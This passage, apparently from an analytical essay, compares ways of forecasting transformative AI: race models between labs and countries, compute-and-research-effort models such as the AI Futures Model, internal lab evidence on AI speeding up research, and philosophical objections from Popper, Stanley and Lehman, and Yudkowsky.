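Uncertainty also affects whether countries race at all. Suppose two countries are evenly matched and the loser gets nothing. By the paper's formulas, when σ is 0.1, a country would pause while its rival races only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. When σ is 0.2, the threshold falls to 2.2, because racing improves the country's odds of winning less.

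In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how much the winner depends on luck. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds. A forecaster who doubts that anyone will succeed has to add that doubt separately, as well as a date, because the model doesn't represent time.

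### If there is no finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but countries will keep developing AI indefinitely. Knowledge also leaks, so a leader that speeds up helps its followers, and labs change places on the leaderboards every month. Arbel and Tokson think a country could win for good only by using its advantage to disable its rival permanently, which is a war aim rather than what most people mean by winning a race.

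The objection is strongest against the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, in which the arrival of the first system settles everything. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation. The objection is much weaker against Fudenberg and Koh's September model, in which firms can race forever without anyone winning. They earn profits continuously and do better when they are ahead.

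Gan could reply that the objection is about the size of one number. If arriving early doesn't help a lab win the prize, the contest disappears from the model, and takeoff lasts 55 months instead of 18. Without a lasting prize, the model would therefore forecast a slow takeoff. But that only follows if the labs know there is no such prize. Developers who wrongly believe there is one will still race for it, and Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race may create one. A race model could then forecast the pace correctly even if it is wrong about what the winner gets.

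Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson. They accept that it might give the first developer a durable lead, but only if progress becomes exponential. They doubt that it will, because research usually has diminishing returns and new data centers need chips and electricity. They expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves.

But even exponential growth wouldn't be enough by itself. Birch could still be only six months behind Alder, as in the earlier example, however large the capability gap became. Whether Alder wins anything permanent depends on what it can do with that gap during those six months. If it could dominate every rival, it would have a "decisive strategic advantage," and the race would have a finish line. None of these models calculates whether such an advantage is possible, since each either assumes a prize or leaves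 it out.

### What holds without the assumed values

None of these models independently derives a date for transformative AI. Han and colleagues choose the number of steps, Fudenberg and Koh set the top speed at 1, and Gan starts from an 18-month figure taken from someone else. The models provide comparisons, such as whether progress is faster or slower than under a common rule, and many of these also depend on assumed values.

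Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms speeds up the industry when the total pool of resources is fixed. In Gan's main case, where every new lab brings its own computing power, takeoff lasts 28 months with two labs, 18 with three and about 15 with four. But that assumes that new labs don't add to the total danger at a given level of research. If they do, Gan finds that labs may do less research as their number grows.

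The models also differ on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if a firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's main case it is worth exactly three times as much, and the other labs don't change their speed.

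The most general result is that developers who gain from being first, and who don't bear all the danger they create, will go faster than they would if they chose their speed together. Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan all reach this result in different ways. It holds only if the danger is large enough. When the danger is below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, both firms are better off racing than pacing, so neither would want an agreement to pace.

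The models are even weaker on who will lead. The leader is certain to win in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, but has no advantage in Gan's, where all the labs are alike. The logistic contest can represent any case between these two, but using it requires knowing σ. Estimating σ would require a record of many contests, showing how often a developer with a given lead reached the next milestone first.

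A forecaster can use these models to adjust a predicted arrival date for transformative AI after news about mergers, secrecy or a binding agreement. The models can't produce the initial date, which most forecasters get from trends in computing power and research effort.

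## Forecasts from computing power and research effort

Some forecasters hold that AI gets more capable because developers use more computing power, employ more researchers and find better algorithms. On this view, analysts can measure all of these inputs and project them forward without knowing which inventions are still to come. Engineers in 1970 could have extended the trend in transistor counts to get a fair idea of how good the chips of 2000 would be, even though they could not have named the inventions behind them. AI may be similar, because so many people are looking for improvements that overall progress can be fairly smooth even if nobody can predict any single one. Anthropic argues that capability has followed computing power for more than a decade, and that most of the gains came from using more of it.

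### How much is enough

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster also needs a threshold, the amount of computing power that would produce transformative AI. The first forecasters based this threshold on the human brain. Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000, and each predicted a date in the late 2020s.

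AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces how later forecasters refined the method. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a brain, and counted better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The combined quantity is called effective compute. If a lab uses four times as many chips, and its software needs half as many for the same result, its effective compute has risen eightfold. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050.

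Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added AI's own contribution to research. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. The model's original estimate for artificial general intelligence was 2040. With newer data, the estimate is the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, also includes the economy's response, such as how much companies invest and what it costs them to build data centers quickly. With its median settings, the estimate is 2034.

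Davidson's forecast moved by about a decade although the model's structure stayed the same. Forecasting from inputs avoids predicting inventions but requires predicting investment and the general rate of algorithmic progress, and those predictions can also be badly wrong.

### An equation for research progress

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed to explain economic growth. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. Then

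rate of change of *S* = δ × *R*^λ × *S*^φ.

Here δ is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is 1, the same effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. If φ is below 1, research has diminishing returns, which here means that the percentage shrinks as software gets better, because researchers have already found the easy improvements.

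Effort combines people, *L*, with the computing power they use for experiments, *C*. A common choice, which METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also makes, is the Cobb-Douglas formula:

*R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α).

If α is 0.5, doubling research chips without adding people raises effort by 41%, since the square root of 2 is 1.41. Doubling both chips and people doubles effort.

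In an invented example, suppose that λ is 1, φ is 0 and α is 0.5, and that Alder's effort and software efficiency both double every year. Alder then gets twice as many research chips as it had planned, and this doubling relative to the plan is permanent.

| Years after the extra chips arrive | Time software takes to double, at that moment's speed | Months ahead of the old schedule |
|---|---|---|
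| 0 | 8.5 months | 0 |
| 1 | 10.2 months | 3.3 |
| 2 | 11.1 months | 4.7 |
| 3 | 11.6 months | 5.4 |
| Long run | 12 months | 6 |

The extra chips speed Alder up by 41% at first, but the effect wears off as Alder uses up the easier improvements sooner. In the end, Alder gains six months and returns to its old pace. If φ were 1, the software would keep improving 41% faster than planned and the gain would grow every year. (The example leaves out the direct benefit of training bigger models on the chips.)

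Once AI does the research, the equation behaves differently because better software provides more research labor. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* summarizes the returns to research in one number, *r*, which in the notation above is λ/(1 − φ). Doubling effort eventually produces *r* doublings of software efficiency. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement provides more than enough labor to repeat it, and progress accelerates even without new chips; if *r* is below 1, progress slows. Forethought adds that software efficiency must eventually approach some limit, which would slow progress in either case.

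### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that bases its threshold on AI's performance on tests instead of on the brain. It replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the project had published eight months earlier.

#### Automating code

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters started with METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. They extended the trend and guessed the horizon an automated coder would need.

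They also bent the trend line, because it could flatten if chips, money or electricity run short, and steepen if AI speeds up AI research. They think each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last, because an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replaced this last assumption with steady exponential growth, the forecast date for an automated coder became five years later, 2034.

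#### Automating research judgment

Faster coding helps a lab set up experiments, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste". The second stage of its forecast ends when AI matches the research taste of the best human researcher, after which the lab no longer needs human researchers.

How long this takes depends on how good AI's research judgment is when coding becomes automatic, how fast that judgment improves afterward, and how much a lab gains from faster coding when it has too few chips to run all its experiments. No long record of AI's research judgment exists to extrapolate from, so the forecasters based their estimate of its improvement on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

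#### Takeoff

The last stage runs from full automation of AI research to superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means an AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional.

Whether takeoff is quick depends mainly on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good experiments get harder to find, a balance similar to the one in Forethought's *r*. The forecasters ask how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes compared with the one before. The table shows how much this ratio matters if the first doubling takes six months, an illustrative figure.

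| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 17 months | 19 months |
| The same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 20% longer | 45 months | 156 months |

The *AI 2027* model used a value close to the first row. In the new model's median case, doublings that come from better judgment alone get 20% longer, as in the last row, but they get shorter in 38% of simulations. More chips and faster coding would speed up progress in either case.

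#### Three revisions in a year

For the December forecast, Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, got a median of late 2030 from the model and moved it to mid 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later. Lifland put the chance of superintelligence at 30% within one year of the automated coder's arrival and 60% within three. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029.

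With Lifland's settings, the old model forecast a slightly stronger kind of coder for January 2027, and the new one forecast it for December 2031. About two of the five extra years arose because AI speeds up research less in the new model before it can fully automate coding. The forecasters hadn't noticed that the old model implicitly set φ to 1, which meant that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Counting the computing power needed for experiments added about another year, and slower projected growth in chips and staff added one more. Lifland and Kokotajlo say these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

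New evidence then moved the dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

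In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying mainly on time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Its preferred measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The next table changes one estimate at a time, counting from mid-August.

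| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

All the alternative values have some support. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for an unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, though employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The uplift needed is 32 in the full AI Futures Model. The 1.04 is the low end of the range in a METR study, and METR thinks its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

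A third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be, because the same people chose the thresholds and all three methods use the same projections of computing power. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but concede that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

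Since August, the project's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government limit or an agreement to pace development delayed the automated coder, that delay would therefore not show that the model was wrong. An automated coder would still fall short of transformative AI, and the forecasts of later stages rest on much weaker evidence.

METR's simpler model, which took about 15 hours of work, provides a partial check. It leaves out research taste and does not allow for full automation of research, yet it still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

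### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published evidence from inside their labs, but described it very differently.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. They were also running more experiments per person than ever, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI concluded that AI was "meaningfully accelerating" research but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these measures of activity.

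In a November follow-up under the same title, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and those choices may have changed since March. People still supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

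Google DeepMind's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The finding drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but people still had to revise about 88% of changes. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi complained that the 217-page report often gave scores without enough context to interpret them.

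The disagreement is smaller if we look only at how fast the models improved. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. DeepMind's increase was larger but not statistically significant, and the lab attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and more chips.

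The research equation suggests that a forecaster should expect an increase of about this size even if AI already helps a lot. If AI doubled researchers' output and α were 0.5, effort would rise by 41%. If better software accounted for half of all progress, the overall pace would then rise by about 20%, and by less as diminishing returns set in. But doubling a lab's research chips would have the same effect, so neither company's index can separate AI's contribution from that of chips.

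Another rough estimate comes from an OpenAI survey of 101 research staff about what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Suppose either sacrifice would exactly cancel the benefit of the agents. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, 0.6^α must then equal 0.7^(1−α), so α is about 0.41, and the agents raise research effort by about 23%, a real gain but far from explosive. This estimate relies on the staff's guesses about hypothetical trades.

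Executives have claimed more than the measurements show. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the lab's faster progress to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop later AI. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described AI helping researchers throughout model development but thought the industry was "pretty far from the end state". The two statements are compatible, because AI can speed up research noticeably while people remain essential. The AI Futures Model includes a long period like this before takeoff.

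The more serious problem for a takeoff forecast is that the work AI does worst may come to limit the speed of research. METR's model uses a rule from computing called Amdahl's law, under which automating a fraction *f* of the work speeds it up by at most 1/(1 − *f*). If agents did half of all research work instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so research would go only twice as fast. At 90% the limit is 10 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. Most of the acceleration comes when nearly all the work is automated, so a modest speed-up in 2026 is poor evidence against a large one later.

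### Computing power or ideas

Forecasters also disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back if labor became almost free. One side thinks it would, because researchers have to test their ideas and large experiments need a lot of chips. On this view, a million AI researchers sharing one data center might achieve little more than a thousand would. The other side thinks better researchers would choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and find methods that need fewer chips.

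The Cobb-Douglas formula takes a middle position by assuming that extra labor can always make up for missing chips, though with diminishing returns. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in a lab's labor, with the same chips, would increase its effort tenfold. If each experiment needed a fixed ratio of people to chips and chips were already short, the extra labor would not increase effort.

*Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using AI companies' behavior to measure how easily compute can replace researchers' work, and vice versa. If labs buy many more chips per researcher when chips become cheap relative to salaries, the two are good substitutes. But the basic formula ignores the size of the leading models. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as those models, labs will buy more chips per researcher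 as models grow, whatever happens to prices, and an economist could mistake this for substitution.

Much of the evidence from labs suggests that computing power matters more than the number of researchers. Pichai says that the whole industry is short of computing power because companies decided how much to order two years earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons, and Astra's share of the computing power for one kind of training experiment fell by more than half in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other work, which made up about 85% of the drop. The researchers' survey answers also imply that computing power matters somewhat more than people, with a weight of 0.59 against 0.41.

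A chip shortage shows that more chips would help, but it doesn't rule out that better ideas would help too. Pichai thinks some scarcity is good for research because it "inspires creativity" and leads to more efficient algorithms.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. This suggests that *r* is above 1, which would favor a fast takeoff. But Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers, who also had far more chips each year. If the extra chips caused some of the improvement, the true *r* is lower. *r* seems to be the most important number in the argument about takeoff, and the available data are not enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.

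### How models of inputs name a leader

The AI Futures Model follows only the leading AI project, so it can't predict who will lead. *AI 2027* assumed that a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by 3 to 9 months. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and in mid 2026 its best company is about six months behind. These numbers shape the story because they determine how much time OpenBrain thinks it can lose and still stay ahead. The AI Futures Project considered the Chinese figures about right in August 2026, when it put the gap at about seven months. Kokotajlo had already written that he no longer expected one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's.

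A forecaster can estimate a lead from each developer's own inputs, which is better than assuming one. Suppose Alder has four times Birch's computing power, both have the same number of researchers, and all these inputs double every year. With the same values as before, Alder's research effort is twice Birch's, so its software is eventually twice as efficient. Alder can also train on four times as many chips, so its effective compute is eight times Birch's. Since effective compute quadruples every year, Alder leads by 18 months. With 11 times Birch's computing power, it would lead by 31 months.

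Those leads are much longer than the gap of roughly seven months between America and China. One likely reason is that the example assumes Alder and Birch work in isolation, while real followers learn from leaders, as they do in Gan's model of two countries.

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic attributes China's short lag partly to talent but mostly to ways around American controls. Chinese companies smuggle chips and rent others in foreign data centers. Anthropic also accuses them of "distillation attacks", using thousands of fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and training their own models on them. It argues that closing these routes might "lock in" the American lead of 12 to 24 months in its first scenario. In support, it cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

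Fewer chips and less copying should both slow a follower down, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Anthropic doesn't show how an elevenfold advantage would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese labs keep up mainly through published research and their own ideas, tighter controls would slow them less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic replies that labs need computing power to discover better algorithms, but this is disputed.

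Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Chinese labs compete with it for customers, often at lower prices, and Anthropic says they copy models like the ones it sells. In the paper, it asks the government to restrict those labs' chips, punish the copying and promote American AI abroad, all of which would help its business. A forecaster can check Anthropic's evidence on chip production against other sources, but should treat the 12 to 24 months as an interested party's estimate of what its preferred policy could achieve.

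Anthropic also expects the lead to keep growing, because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". In the example of Alder and Birch, a fixed advantage in computing power gives a fixed lead in months. The lead grows only if the advantage in inputs grows, either because China's chipmakers fall further behind or because the leader's better AI takes over more of its research. Anthropic expects both, and for the first it cites an analysis of the chipmakers' plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

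## The argument that research cannot be forecast this way

Technology trees, race models and calculations from inputs all predict future research from something visible today, such as a list of prerequisites, the size of a prize or the number of chips. Some critics think future research can't be predicted from anything visible today. Some of their reasons count against any forecast with a date, while others mainly count against predicting who will lead.

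### Predicting an idea means having it

In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. His reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, was that new knowledge strongly influences history and no society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future. If physicists could say today exactly what they will discover in 2040, they would already have discovered it.

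The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the argument with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just done so by describing it.

MacIntyre limits the argument to radically new concepts. Anyone who knows about birds and machines can predict a flying machine, because the idea combines two old ones. Transformative AI can be predicted in the same way, because its definition describes what a system does, such as most paid work at roughly the cost of human workers, which people already understand. Forecasters can therefore accept Popper's argument and still predict that such a system will arrive, though they can't describe how it will work if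 the method depends on a concept that nobody has yet. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of television, which people predicted at the start of the 20th century without knowing how to make a set.

Mises Wire also gives a more basic reply. Popper defines future knowledge as what we don't know yet, so it is true by definition that we don't know it. A teacher could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, logic alone can't show that AI developers still need an idea they lack. In *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, Lagerspetz (2004) defends Popper against some critics but concludes that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism, Popper's name for the belief that history is predictable.

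A forecaster can also predict the rate of results without knowing their content. If a field has solved about 40 open problems a year for a decade, a fair forecast for next year is 40, give or take about six. MacIntyre accepts something close to this. He thinks scholars can explain how often discoveries occur in a given period, and cites Price, who proposed the chance model of multiple discovery.

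MacIntyre's second argument comes from mathematics. He thinks a program that could pick out formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years would need a general method for telling provable formulas from the rest. The logician Alonzo Church showed that no such method exists for any system rich enough to include arithmetic. But a program that has to find only some of the formulas could do so without a general method, by searching for new proofs and listing what it finds. A forecaster could also be right most of the time despite Church's result.

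Popper's distinction between trends and laws is a bigger problem for forecasts based on computing power. The growth of computing power is only a trend, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Natural scientists mostly make conditional predictions, of the form "if this happens, that will follow". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, which isn't true of human society.

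This is a fair warning, and Davidson's forecast moved by about a decade for roughly this reason. But forecasters can make their forecasts conditional, as Popper recommends, by giving the date that follows if investment keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at stated rates. Popper also accepted that trends are useful in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hudelson thinks Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible.

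### Stepping stones that look like something else

The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman make a more practical objection in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps towards an ambitious invention seldom resemble it, so people looking for the invention overlook them. Early electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, for example, but the engineers who developed the tubes were working on radio and telephones.

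Stanley and Lehman noticed the same thing on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and software produced variations of them. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, as the eyes gradually became wheels. A visitor trying to breed a car would have had no reason to choose the face.

If they are right, experts who map the milestones to transformative AI will tend to list things that look like partial versions of it, and may miss the real prerequisites. Nobody can check the map until someone builds transformative AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the problem to a jigsaw puzzle in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). To know that AI is decades away, experts would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find, and they probably won't know that until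 the puzzle is complete. An expert who says that only one piece is missing would need the same knowledge.

Stanley and Lehman accept that planning works for modest goals, only a step or two beyond what people can already do. So a map can still help with the last steps toward a goal, and its forecasts should improve as the goal gets closer.

The reply about rates also works here, up to a point. Nobody could have predicted which picture would lead to a car, but a site with thousands of visitors was likely to produce some surprising pictures every month. A large research field may find useful stepping stones just as regularly. That regularity helps a forecaster only if they are counting the people who will find them. If the missing step turns up in neuroscience or pure mathematics, the number of chips and researchers at AI companies is a poor measure of the effort going into finding it.

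### When the method changes

In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), imaginary versions of earlier forecasters defend their dates against him. He mainly argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third.

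In 1988, Moravec forecast human-level AI by 2010 because he expected supercomputers to match the brain by then, at about 10 trillion operations per second. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI still hadn't arrived by 2010.

In an invented example, Alder's computing power doubles every year, and better algorithms halve the amount it needs every two years. The gap between the computing power it has and the amount it needs then shrinks by one and a half doublings a year.

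| Computing power needed now, compared with what Alder has | What happens to the method | Time until Alder has enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | Steady improvement | 6.6 years |
| 1,000,000 times as much | Steady improvement | 13.3 years |
| 1,000,000 times as much | In year 3, someone finds a method that needs a thousandth as much | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times as much | Extra computing power stops helping | Unknown, until someone finds another method |

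The hardware forecast is the same in every row, so a forecaster could get it exactly right and still get the date wrong by seven years or more.

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing power transformative AI needs by studying the brain, but their estimates vary widely. Moravec's was 10^13 operations per second and Kurzweil's was 2 × 10^16. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 10^20 to 10^21. Computing power that doubled every year would take 23 to 27 years to get from the first figure to the last. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is the wrong place to look. It runs on about 20 watts, but we can't predict when AI will arrive from when a computer can draw 20 watts. Computers may differ from brains as much in how they use calculations as in how they use electricity.

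Changes of method are also hard to predict. In 1988 programmers usually wrote an AI program and ran it, so Moravec had little reason to count the computing power needed to train one. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 separate models. According to Yudkowsky, nobody then had a standard way to improve a system by using much more computing power. Cotra's forecast assumes that developers can do this with large neural networks. Yudkowsky thinks only a handful of leading researchers could have predicted that in 2006.

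Cotra's model accounts for better algorithms by assuming they halve the computing power needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky points out that, at that rate, the methods of 2006 should match any AI of 2021 if they had about 50 times as much computing power. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to find ways to train networks with many layers. This is a good objection to assuming that new methods reduce the computing power needed at a steady rate, but it is less damaging to a forecast over several decades, where the average rate could still be about right if the methods changed several times.

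Forecasters can also treat their date as an upper limit. If today's method would work with enough chips, transformative AI should arrive no later than the chips do, and a better method can only bring it sooner. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows whether today's method would work at any scale. In 2021 he suspected that the design behind OpenAI's GPT models would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models in 2026 are far beyond that level, but this only partly tests his guess because developers have also changed how they train them. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions held up, though a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

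### Fifty years away

Yudkowsky supports his case with famous misjudgements. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one.

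The cases are less alike than they look. Wright told his story in a 1908 speech, by which time it made a good anecdote. Yudkowsky describes Rutherford's remark as being about nuclear fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Rutherford was talking about breaking up atoms by firing particles at them, which took more energy than it released. He was right about that method, but his forecast failed because another method was found. His remark is therefore a better example of Yudkowsky's point about changes of method than of an expert misjudging his own work.

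Fermi's 90% left a 10% chance that he was wrong, so one miss doesn't show that his estimate was bad. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying, a year later, that net power from fission would be fifty years off if it was possible at all. But Yudkowsky admits he has no citation for this, so it shouldn't count for much.

A bigger problem with collecting cases like these is that people remember the forecasts that failed spectacularly and forget the rest. Suppose experts say that each of 200 inventions is fifty years away, and that each invention really has a 2% chance of arriving each year until it does. The average wait is then exactly fifty years, so the experts are correct on average. Even so, about eight of the 200 will arrive within two years, and a historian looking for bad forecasts could quote the ones about those eight.

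Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. But he claims that experts feel the same whether an invention is near or decades away. They can't see how to build it, they judge the distance by how hard the work is with today's tools, and they say "fifty years". Most of them also don't know what the leading project knows, and the best-informed people determine when an invention arrives.

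At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best recent score was between 50% and 60%, and within a few months a paper reported up to 70%. The prediction hadn't failed, but Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel's talk of distant AI wasn't based on any model of progress.

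That is a reasonable complaint about the panel, but it applies less to forecasters who, like the AI Futures Project, publish their assumptions and revise their dates when the assumptions fail. Famous misjudgements also can't establish how often experts are wrong. That would require collecting all the forecasts of a certain kind, including those that were right and those that were too early. Yudkowsky himself made one that was too early. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic estimate for AI that improves itself to superhuman level was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015.

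### A steady total and an uncertain order

Critics can also argue that most of a field's progress comes from a few big results, which an average rate hides. This would weaken forecasts of who leads more than forecasts of pace, as another example with Alder and Birch shows.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are equally good, and each makes an average of 50 small advances a year, worth one point each. Their combined total then averages 100 points a year. If the advances are independent, the standard deviation of that total (roughly, the typical size of the error) is the square root of 100, or 10 points. The difference between their scores also has a standard deviation of 10 points, which one developer takes about 2.4 months to earn.

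Now suppose that half the points come from breakthroughs worth 25 points each, and that the two developers together make two of these a year on average. The yearly total still averages 100, but the standard deviation rises to 36.

| Source of progress | Period | Typical error in the total | Typical gap between the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small advances only | 1 year | 10% | 2.4 months |
| Small advances only | 10 years | 3% | 8 months |
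| Half from breakthroughs | 1 year | 36% | 9 months |
| Half from breakthroughs | 10 years | 11% | 27 months |

Over time, the percentage error in the total shrinks because good and bad years partly cancel out, but the gap between the rivals keeps growing because nothing in the example pulls them back together. With breakthroughs, a ten-year forecast of the total would typically be off by about 14 months of the field's progress. The rivals would typically be more than two years apart by then, and nobody could have predicted which would be ahead.

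Real developers copy each other, which keeps them closer together but makes it easier for one to overtake another. The developer that makes a breakthrough may not gain the most from it. Google, for example, published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

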